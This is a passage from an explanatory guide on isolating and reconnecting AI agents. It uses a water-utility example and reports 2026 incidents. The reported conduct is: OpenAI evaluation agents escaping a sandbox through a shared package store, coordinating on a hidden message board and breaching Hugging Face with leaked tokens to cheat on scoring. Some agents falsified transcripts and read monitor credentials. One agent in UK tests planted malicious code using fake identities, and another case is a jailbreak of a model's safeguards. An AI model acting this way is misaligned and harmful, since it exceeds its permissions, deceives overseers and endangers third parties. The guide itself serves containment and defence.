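If staff block outbound traffic before they hold the pumps, they deal with the less urgent danger first. An agent that sends the pumps a command every two seconds can send 150 in the five minutes staff might spend on the outbound rules.

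Revoking credentials first is quick and precise, but the agent then gets errors while it still has network access, and it may look for another login. If staff have already blocked egress, it has fewer places to look. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents couldn't find a file it needed for a task and tried to get it from Hugging Face with a user's token that was already public. No one had revoked anything in that case, but an agent that loses its login could respond in the same way.

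Clearing the task queue before revoking credentials can waste effort, since an agent with a working login can refill the queue. A sub-agent that is still running may do the same.

Wiping and rebuilding the agent's machine at once can destroy evidence that staff need to find other affected systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files first, they might have taken longer to connect the two investigations.

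If the utility doesn't tell the owners of dependent systems about the cut, they may treat it as an ordinary fault. Billing staff might re-enable a disabled account, or an engineer might restart the gateway and start the cascade described earlier. But an AI agent might read the notice if it is sent through the wrong channel. When Anthropic's staff discussed a working malicious prompt on Slack, the company's messaging system, one of them pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The utility should notify the owners by telephone or another channel that no agent can read.

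## Checking that the isolated AI cannot act by another route

After the utility's staff finish the runbook, the agent may still have routes they didn't know about, and it may have left behind tasks that run without it. Their screens will probably show no activity from the agent, but they should still check for both before they narrow the hold on the pumps.

### Six kinds of remaining path

A test that finds a live password won't find a timed job, so each kind of path needs its own check.

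| Remaining path | Example at the water utility | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service left open | The update service still fetches files when the agent asks | Send each open service a harmless request of the kind the agent could send |
| A credential valid elsewhere | A copied token still opens the pump gateway | Try every revoked credential at every service that accepted it |
| Another running copy | A planner runs a second agent with the same settings | Compare running programs and the model provider's usage records with the list of agents |
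| An agent that took in its output | A maintenance agent plans repairs from the bad forecast | Trace which agents read the output, and hold their actions until someone has reviewed them |
| A scheduled or delegated task | A timed job will start a pump at 2 a.m. | List every job and request the agent created, and keep watching until the last one is due |
| A person acting on its messages | A technician resets a pump because the agent emailed to ask | Find everyone the agent contacted and telephone them |

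A shared service is easy to miss as a route because the agent's own traffic has stopped. If the update service fetches a file at the agent's request, the firewall records a connection from the update service and none from the agent.

Copies of the AI matter most when the problem is in the model or its instructions, because a second agent would make the same mistakes using its own credentials. If the provider's records show usage after the cutoff that doesn't come from any listed agent, someone is probably running an unlisted copy.

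Operators can use read logs, like the ones Airlock keeps, to find agents that read the bad output. Without such logs, the utility has to assume that every agent with access to the data store has read the bad output.

Scheduled tasks determine how long staff have to keep watching. If the agent created a job that runs on the first of each month, staff who watch for only a week could miss it.

The route through people is the hardest to close with network equipment. If the agent emailed a technician before the cut to ask for a second login, a helpful technician who hasn't heard about the incident could give the agent its access back.

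### OpenAI's attempts to contain its agents

The Hugging Face incident involved several of these paths, and OpenAI closed some of them, then found others. The incident began with a shared service, Artifactory, the internal package store described earlier. OpenAI tested its models in sandboxes, some of which had no internet access. OpenAI explains that the models still needed to install software, so it let them use Artifactory, intending to reduce direct contact between the sandboxes and the internet.

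On 12 May 2026, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

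On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

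No customer depended on that evaluation, so stopping it over a false alarm would only have wasted some computing time and delayed the work. Under the expected-loss rule, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified stopping it. But scanning is normal behaviour in a test of hacking skills, and the staff may have seen it as a strange trick rather than a sign of wider danger.

The agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory fail late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an account and programs that agents had put there. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July with an empty message board. New workloads no longer received the shared login, and Artifactory rejected the requests that agents had used to become administrators. At about midday it also blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses.

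OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 35 hours after the three refusals, an agent reached a public website through Artifactory. By that afternoon, agents had started a new message board in a different part of the same service.

The refusals on 6 July confirmed only that those three attempts failed. The agents still had access to Artifactory, which could have had another flaw. OpenAI notes that it had trained its research model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available. Anything the model had learned from the agents' messages would have remained after the rebuild erased them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the message board was.

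On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July, agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several parts of its network. They left a program there that checked a public page for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had cut off its agents at that point, the program would have kept running at Hugging Face.

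OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it didn't stop it. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but they don't know which.

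Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which makes sense when nobody can be sure what an intruder has copied.

Agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network. An alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally led the company to stop the runs, which it began doing at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

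On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting and temporarily cut outbound network access for every workload in that research environment. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, on 29 July, they shut down another version of the model, which the earlier report had missed and which they had found running with little traffic.

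OpenAI stopped these agents and reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, although other research lost network access. Because the agents ran in a research environment separate from the products, the case offers little evidence about cutting off an agent that shares systems with a live service.

### A warning about agents or a badly built sandbox

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway, mainly because they hoped to learn how the evaluation was scored and then cheat on it.

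Others blame the sandbox. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia, calls its security "extremely lax" and says the agents communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the hack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue.

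OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. Its agents shared one login, and its staff saw the message board in May and again in June. The company also found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents and sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings.

The figure of 700 in 1,200 is not a rebuttal to the critics, because agents in a better sandbox would have had no board to join. It also comes from a small and unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board. Many of those agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

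But lax security explains the events of May and June better than it explains what happened on 8 July. By then OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, and the agents got out through a previously unknown one. A stricter operator could have removed Artifactory altogether, as OpenAI did after 20 July, but every workload that installed software through it would have needed another source. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

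The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle the dispute, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It had also withdrawn the main model from use, so the researchers couldn't run tests on it. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, but twice invited them back to study more data, for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questions why OpenAI imposed such limits. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that agents had also hijacked public websites to coordinate, so the message board in Artifactory was not their only channel.

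OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the harness and instructions from Codex, its programming product. In these preliminary experiments, the rate at which agents broke into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so they need independent confirmation, but 700 in 1,200 is not a good estimate of the rate for an ordinary office agent.

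### What agents left behind in the UK tests

An agent can leave a path open without escaping from its sandbox. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attack two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

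AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the counts are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

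AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. This stopped the agents, but the accounts they had created and the messages they had sent remained online. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had also reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI had to work with GitHub, the website where much of this happened, to remove the material and notify the users the agent had contacted.

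### Testing the cut from outside

Staff should verify a cut by watching the isolated zone from equipment that the agent has never controlled, because the agent's own records may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

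At the utility, staff could watch from the outbound proxy, the pump gateway and the switch that connects the agent's segment to the rest of the network. The gateway's record is the most useful because every remote pump command passes through the gateway. Staff can compare this record with the control room's list of commands. If the record includes a command that nobody in the control room sent, the cut has failed, even if staff don't yet know which route the agent used.

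Staff should test a monitor before they rely on it. They can run a program in the agent's segment that attempts a forbidden but harmless connection. The network should block the attempt, and the monitor should record it. If the monitor records nothing, staff can't conclude anything from the absence of earlier records.

The test program should then send requests to every service the segment can still reach, including kinds of requests the agent hasn't tried. OpenAI plans to use automatic probers that regularly test its controls, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The utility could leave a fake pump password in the data store as a decoy. No employee or program has a legitimate reason to use it, so the utility should investigate any attempt to log in with it.

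Staff also need to test the revoked credentials by using every password, key and token the agent held to send a harmless request, such as one for a pump's status, to each service that used to accept it. They should do this from a machine outside the agent's segment, because the firewall might block a request from inside it and hide that the credential still works. In the earlier example, this test at 14:10 would have shown that the gateway still accepted the sub-agent's token, which was not due to expire for another 40 minutes. Staff should also try to renew each token, in case the login service will still issue a replacement.

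An incident can produce more records than people can read. Hugging Face had over 17,000 logged events and used AI to reconstruct what happened in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. A utility could set up such a model in advance.

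Analysis done by an AI also needs checking. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made some errors that took the researchers a while to notice. They also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, since it had taken part in the attack. Using a model other than the one under investigation would reduce that risk, but people still have to check a sample of the original records.

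### Why silence is weak evidence

When an agent makes no requests, someone watching the traffic can't tell whether it has no routes left or is waiting. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent told the others that a token no longer worked. Another got an error, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

An agent's programs can also act after the agent has stopped. During the ExploitGym runs, some agents set up automatic programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running.

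A short calculation shows how little a quiet hour tells the operators. Let p be the chance that a path remains, and u the chance that the AI would visibly use such a path within an hour. After one silent hour, the chance that a path remains is

p(1 − u) / (p(1 − u) + 1 − p)

If p is 20% and u is 30%, the result is about 15%, so an hour of silence has lowered the probability only slightly. If staff instead run a test that would find an existing path 90% of the time, a clean result lowers it to 2.4%, using the same formula with 90% in place of u. Staff would need between six and seven silent hours to learn as much. If the AI is deliberately waiting, u is close to zero, and they would learn almost nothing however long they watched.

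### Stand-down drills

Operators can find many remaining paths before an incident by running drills. Homeland Security News Wire describes a *stand-down drill* as a test of whether an agent ordered to stop has lost access to systems and ceased all activity. It recommends that organisations give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey such an order, and that they also test agents working together as a team.

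One reason to test a team is that the chance of at least one agent failing to stop grows with the number of agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing to stop and the failures are independent, a group of 50 has a 39% chance of at least one failure. Agents can also pass work to each other. On 9 July the agent that had started the new message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. If operators had stopped only the first agent after the handoff, the work would have continued.

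The utility could run a drill like this:

1. Set several agents to work on a copy of the pump system, with some tasks delegated to other agents and some scheduled for later.
2. Order one agent to stop, without warning, and see whether the others continue its work or try to restore its access.
3. Cut off the whole group with the runbook, whether or not the agents obeyed the order.
4. Record when the last outside action took place, and try all the revoked credentials.
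5. Keep watching until the last scheduled task is overdue.

The order to stop and the network cut need separate tests because either can fail without the other, and the cut has to work even on an agent that disobeys the order. The utility fails the drill if any pump command or internet request from the group gets through after staff have declared the cut complete, even if every agent has reported that it stopped.

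One successful drill is weak evidence that the cut works. In the AISI tests, agents acted outside their scope in about 8% of runs. If a group of agents got around the cut that often, there would still be a 43% chance of ten drills all succeeding. The utility would need about 35 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Most of these can run automatically on the copy, so staff only need to practise the parts that require people.

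Agents may also behave differently if they can tell that a drill isn't real. AISI can't yet say when the agents in its tests understood that they were acting on the real internet. The utility should therefore run some drills on the live system, at a quiet hour with the tank nearly full and someone ready to run the pumps by hand. A live drill also shows which services fail when the agents stop. The utility should repeat these drills whenever an agent gets a new tool or account, since either can open a route that the last drill didn't cover.

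## Keeping dependent services running and reconnecting safely

Any service that fails in a live drill needs a fallback mode before operators cut off the AI for real. The fallback helps only if it starts before users run out of time and doesn't share the fault that prompted the cutoff.

### Five fallback modes

The water utility could replace its pump-scheduling agent in five ways. The entries below are rough estimates. Unless noted otherwise, they assume that staff have prepared and tested each mode.

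| Fallback mode | Switching time | Loss of performance | Could it share the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Minutes from the control room, hours if staff have to drive to the pumps | Higher electricity bills, slower reactions, more slips | Only if staff rely on the agent's forecasts or other bad data |
| Fixed rule-based controller | Seconds, if it is already running | Higher electricity bills | Only if it reads the same bad data |
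| Earlier version of the model | Minutes | Usually small | Often, because it had similar training and uses the same instructions, tools and data |
| Another provider's model | Minutes with a tested connection, weeks without one | Hard to predict before testing | Less often, but it uses the same instructions, tools and data |
| Reduced service | Minutes to hours | Some customers get less water, or none | Not in the part that stops, but the rest still needs one of the other modes |

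A fixed controller might start a pump when the tank is 40% full and stop it at 90%. It ignores electricity prices, but engineers can check in advance how it will respond to any tank level. The gateway has to reject the agent's commands before the controller takes over, or the agent and the controller could send the pumps conflicting commands.

Switching to another model helps mainly if the fault is in the model. If the agent followed instructions that somebody planted in the data store, a different model that reads the same store may follow them too.

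Reduced service gives staff more time to arrange something better. If the utility lowers the pressure and persuades factories to stop drawing water, water use might fall from 500 to 200 cubic metres an hour. Without the pumps, the tank would then last 15 hours instead of six.

### When customers lost Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 many businesses had to replace a model at short notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government applied export controls to it and the closely related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

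The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Operators face the same problem when an AI shares a password with other services, because revoking the password cuts them all off.

According to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the company suspended Fable 5 for all users of its gateway, which gives developers access to many models through one connection. Vercel didn't know if or when access would return, but its users could still reach Anthropic's other models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer can usually change models on a gateway by editing one setting, but checking that the new model does the job properly takes longer.

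The suspension was a mild test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and most customers probably still had an older model that worked. A business that had built its products around one model for a year would find a suspension harder to handle. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, advises against letting anything critical depend on a single model.

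A model from a second provider may have the same fault. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic disagreed with the government's order, so it had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was no worse than its rivals. A customer who switched models because of this behaviour would still have needed to check whether the replacement did the same thing.

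### Why a fallback fails when first needed

Staff who rarely run a service by hand get worse at it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause workers to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI's output against vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against what they can see and hear. This keeps some of those skills in use while the AI works normally.

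A fallback can also depend on something the operators have just disconnected. If the fixed controller reads tank levels from the shared data store, it stops working when the store goes offline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance on isolating operational technology, lists services that office and control networks often share, including login, name lookup, storage, backups and time synchronisation. Without time synchronisation, a controller's clock can drift, and the controller may then run a schedule at the wrong hour or reject a valid login.

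The directorate and its partners recommend periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only some of them may miss dependencies. For example, if the utility disconnects only the pump gateway, the data store keeps running, so the test may not reveal that the gateway depends on it. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the isolation plan. Staff may be unable to open a file on a server they have just cut off.

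The third problem is volume. Suppose the utility uses another AI agent to handle 200 customer reports an hour around the clock. Each staff member needs six minutes per report, so 12 people can handle 120 an hour. If the operators cut off the agent, the backlog grows by 80 reports an hour and reaches 640 after eight hours. If the agent then comes back and can handle 300 reports an hour, it needs another 6.4 hours to catch up.

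The staff can still protect the people who most need help. If 60 of the 200 reports concern burst pipes or unsafe water, staff can deal with those first and then handle 60 of the other 140. But this depends on how practised they are. If people who haven't done the job for a year need 15 minutes for each report, 12 of them can handle only 48 an hour, so even the urgent reports pile up.

A long cut also needs far more people than a short one. There are 168 hours in a week, so it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to cover one post around the clock. Twelve posts need about 50 people, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

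### Norsk Hydro's weeks of manual work

When ransomware struck the aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019, the company isolated its entire IT network to stop further damage, then had to run much of its business by hand. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants while others switched to manual operation. Staff pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees.

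The results varied widely between divisions. The energy business and the bauxite and alumina business ran normally, and the divisions that smelt and roll aluminium stayed close to normal with more manual work. But the division that shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders fell to half capacity, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). By 28 March, three of its four units had recovered to 80–85%, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). The fourth, which makes building systems, had been almost at a standstill two days earlier and had reached only 40–50%.

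In Hydro's parts business, workers could operate the machines but often didn't know what to make. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* explains that Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, the tools that shape the metal, and used software to tell workers which one each job needed. Employees had lost access to both that software and the customers' orders. They phoned customers, asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts, and printed the orders using old computers from storage.

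Hydro's hydropower plants escaped the attack. Emergency-preparedness rules required them to keep their systems separate from the company's IT, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil. The factories struggled to work manually for long without customer lists and order books, according to the same feature. A dependency map should therefore include the information people need to do the AI's job, and the utility should keep a recent copy of that information where staff can still reach it after the cut.

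Hydro first estimated the cost of the ransomware attack for 2019 at 650–750 million Norwegian kroner and later at about 800 million, roughly $90 million at the time. These figures include damage from the ransomware as well as losses from working without the network, so they don't measure the cost of isolation alone.

### What security agencies recommend

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2025 guidance specifically for AI in operational technology. They ask operators to:

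- install failsafes that return any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for switching to a non-AI system, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance limit
- add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety procedures and incident plans
- list every AI component and everything that relies on it
- negotiate contracts that let the operator control when to disable AI features

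The guidance also suggests asking suppliers whether a product can work on site without a constant internet connection. It advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and operators have to choose their own thresholds. For example, the water utility could have the fixed controller take over whenever the tank falls below 30%, or whenever the agent's schedule would bring it below that level.

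Other guidance from these agencies covers much longer cuts. The agencies were planning for state-backed hackers rather than misbehaving AI, but the pumps need the same support either way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) aims to keep critical services running for three months while vital systems are off the internet and every other network. CISA's version, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes operating safely in isolation "for weeks to months".

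Contract and licence terms can get in the way of a cut that long. CISA asks suppliers to identify terms that would block isolation or recovery, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. For example, if a pump controller has to renew its licence online every 30 days, it won't keep working through three months offline. Isolated computers also miss security updates. Staff may have to carry data in on USB sticks, and the machine that scans those sticks for malware may be out of date too.

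The directorate's 2026 guidance recommends isolating systems in stages and deciding in advance what will trigger each one. Its example, for a fictitious electricity company, has five stages:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control network.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all links between the control network and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other control networks, such as those of neighbouring grids.
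5. Isolate the control network completely.

This plan assumes that the threat comes from outside. An AI on the office network would lose its access by stage three, but one running inside the control network would still be there after stage five, isolated along with the equipment. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. If the utility's agent could only propose schedules for a planner to enter, the utility would lose only those proposals by cutting it off.

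A water utility's pumping stations may be miles apart and linked by a telephone company's lines, and the directorate and its partners accept that complete physical isolation may then be impossible. They recommend treating those lines as hostile, using a dedicated device to encrypt everything that crosses them, and planning for their loss. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* calls the advice on hostile lines especially relevant for its members, who run water systems.

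### Parts that can run alone

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "isolation" to mean the ability to disconnect systems and keep operating them independently. This requires more than severing links, and power engineers already have to do it. When a fault could spread through a grid, they can deliberately split the grid into separate *islands*, a technique called *controlled islanding*. Power stations in each island have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the frequency of the current drops, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage, blacking out the whole island.

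Suppose the north of a power grid produces 900 megawatts and uses 700, while the south produces 500 and uses 700. If engineers cut the lines between them, the fault can't spread across, but the south is 200 megawatts short and has to disconnect customers within seconds. The north has to reduce its output by the same amount. The engineers may do better to cut somewhere else, even if that means cutting more lines, so that each side produces closer to what it uses.

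The minimum-cut calculation doesn't require each side of the cut to work without the other, so the utility has to check this separately. The pumps need a schedule, tank readings, a login service and an accurate clock. The billing office may need meter readings that arrive through the control network. If one side would lack something essential, staff can put a local copy there beforehand or choose a different cut.

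### Reconnecting

Before grid engineers reconnect two separated sections of a grid, they match the sections' frequency, voltage and timing, because joining mismatched sections can damage equipment. An AI and the systems around it also get out of sync during a cut, as schedules go out of date and staff change settings by hand.

Staff need to find the cause before reconnecting anything. Otherwise they may close one route and miss another, as OpenAI did before it restarted its evaluations on 7 July. If they can't find the cause, they can let the agent read data but not send commands.

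They should then rebuild the agent's machine, and any other machine it may have altered, from a backup made before the trouble started. Suppose the erratic schedules began on a Monday, but staff find an unexplained login in the logs from the previous Thursday. Sunday's backup could already contain the problem, so they need one from Wednesday or earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping tested backups offline and including the equipment's built-in software and settings. Staff should also check the agent's stored memory, because a fresh copy of the agent could read a planted instruction in its old notes.

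Rebuilding can be a large job. Hydro checked every PC and server in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Before a rebuilt machine goes back on the network, it also needs the security updates it missed.

Staff should issue new credentials only after the rebuild, because a compromised machine could leak them. If the agent shared an account with other programs, staff should give the agent its own at the same time.

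Finally, they restore the links one at a time. Each link needs a test and a way back in case the test fails.

| Link to restore | Test before the next one | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Data store to update service | The store's list of machines matches a count by IT staff | Use a saved copy of the list |
| Data store to gateway, with schedules that planners write | The pumps follow the schedule for a full day | Staff type in the schedule |
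| Agent to data store, in a folder the gateway doesn't read | Planners compare a week of the agent's schedules with their own | Disable the agent's new account |
| Gateway to the agent's folder, with fixed limits on what it accepts | The tank stays within safe levels for a week | The fixed controller takes over |
| Agent to update service, then agent to gateway | The logs show only requests and commands that staff expect | Block the link again |

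Staff restore the agent's direct link to the gateway last because it is the agent's fastest route to the pumps. The utility valued the link at $2,000 an hour, so waiting is expensive, but a harmful command could cost far more. Staff should delete old schedules and queued requests before they restore any link, or the gateway may carry out days of outdated commands. If many programs would otherwise reconnect at once, staff need to let them in gradually to avoid the kind of overload that prolonged Amazon's outage.

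A week without a bad schedule is weak evidence that the agent has been repaired. An unrepaired agent with a 1 in 30 chance of producing a bad schedule each day would have a 79% chance of a week without one. Before reconnecting the rebuilt agent to the pumps, staff can learn more by giving it the data that preceded the original failure.

The AI that returns may also differ from the one the operators cut off. Anthropic brought its models back in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. It gave Fable 5 a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, an older model. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users said it performed worse than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A business that relied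 on the first version would have needed to repeat its tests before switching back, even though the model's name was the same.

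## Who may order an AI to be cut off

The water utility can disable its agent's accounts, but if the agent's model runs at an outside provider, only the provider can stop the model. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the company's own head of IT should shut off AI that is part of the company's software. They control different links, so each can cut different ones.

### Who controls which links

| Party | What it can cut | What it can't reach |
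|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's answers, for one account or for every customer | The customer's passwords, timed jobs and equipment |
| Cloud host | The servers, network links and cloud accounts it rents out | Machines that belong to anyone else |
| Company using the AI | The agent's harness, credentials and links to internal systems | The model, and other customers' agents that run on it |
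| Owner of a dependent system | Requests from the AI to that system | Everything else the AI does |

One company can fill several of these roles. A provider that runs both the model and the harness, as Anthropic does in its managed service, can stop an agent's actions as well as its decisions.

Jason Rebholz, a co-founder of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today. He advises IT teams to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out of their systems. This advice suits the utility, whose staff know what each pump supplies. But the model's provider may notice a fault first, because it can see the same odd behaviour in many accounts, though it may not know that one of them belongs to a water utility.

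### What contracts should settle in advance

If the provider's monitor flags the utility's agent at 3 a.m. and the contract lets the provider suspend the account without warning, the pumps may lose their schedule while nobody is watching. But requiring the utility's consent means the agent keeps running if nobody answers the phone. The contract could let either company pause the agent without the other's consent, but let only the utility's duty manager order a cut that stops the pumps. The control room should be able to reject the agent's commands without asking anyone.

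The provider should give notice before a cut when it can. If the danger is too urgent for that, the provider should telephone the control room immediately and explain what it has cut and for how long. The contract must also specify who may reconnect the agent. Otherwise the provider might restore the account after its own review while the utility is still investigating.

Liability for a mistaken cut affects how quickly each company will act. In the earlier expected-loss example, the 3.3% threshold for a selective cut assumed that one party bore both the lost service and the harm. Suppose the provider has to repay the full 30 in lost service but would bear only 100 of the 1,000 in harm. Cutting off a dangerous agent then saves the provider 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it does better to wait until the chance that the agent is dangerous reaches 30/90, or 33%. A provider that pays nothing for lost service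 may instead cut off an agent on very little evidence.

If the provider bears the same share of both losses, the threshold returns to its original level. If that share is a tenth, for example, the threshold is 3/90, or 3.3%. A contract could set equal shares, or excuse mistaken cuts that follow an agreed trigger. The contract can't fully account for the hospital that needs the water, because the hospital isn't a party to it.

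A contract can't prevent a cut that a government orders, but it can require the provider to tell the customer at once and keep the customer's data and logs available.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, which would create a power to order an AI to be cut off. The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so they could change without another vote in Congress.

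The companies would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, the computing that produces the model's answers
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

Suspending one account comes closest to a selective cut. The provider could stop the utility's agent while the billing office kept using the same model, if the two had separate accounts.

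The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including throttling, disabling one capability, and moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says developers would have to be able to throttle their AI. Under the bill's text, the secretary's rules would determine whether developers must have that ability or prepare a backup.

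The protection for infrastructure has a similar gap. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The subsection that grants the power to issue orders doesn't repeat that duty. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A sensible secretary would consider the effect on a hospital's water supply when judging what is proportionate, but under the text, the order has to be proportionate only to the incident. Applying the expected-loss rule also requires an estimate of the harm that the cut itself would do.

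Before ordering anything, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a *covered incident* has already occurred. The term includes:

- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
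- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

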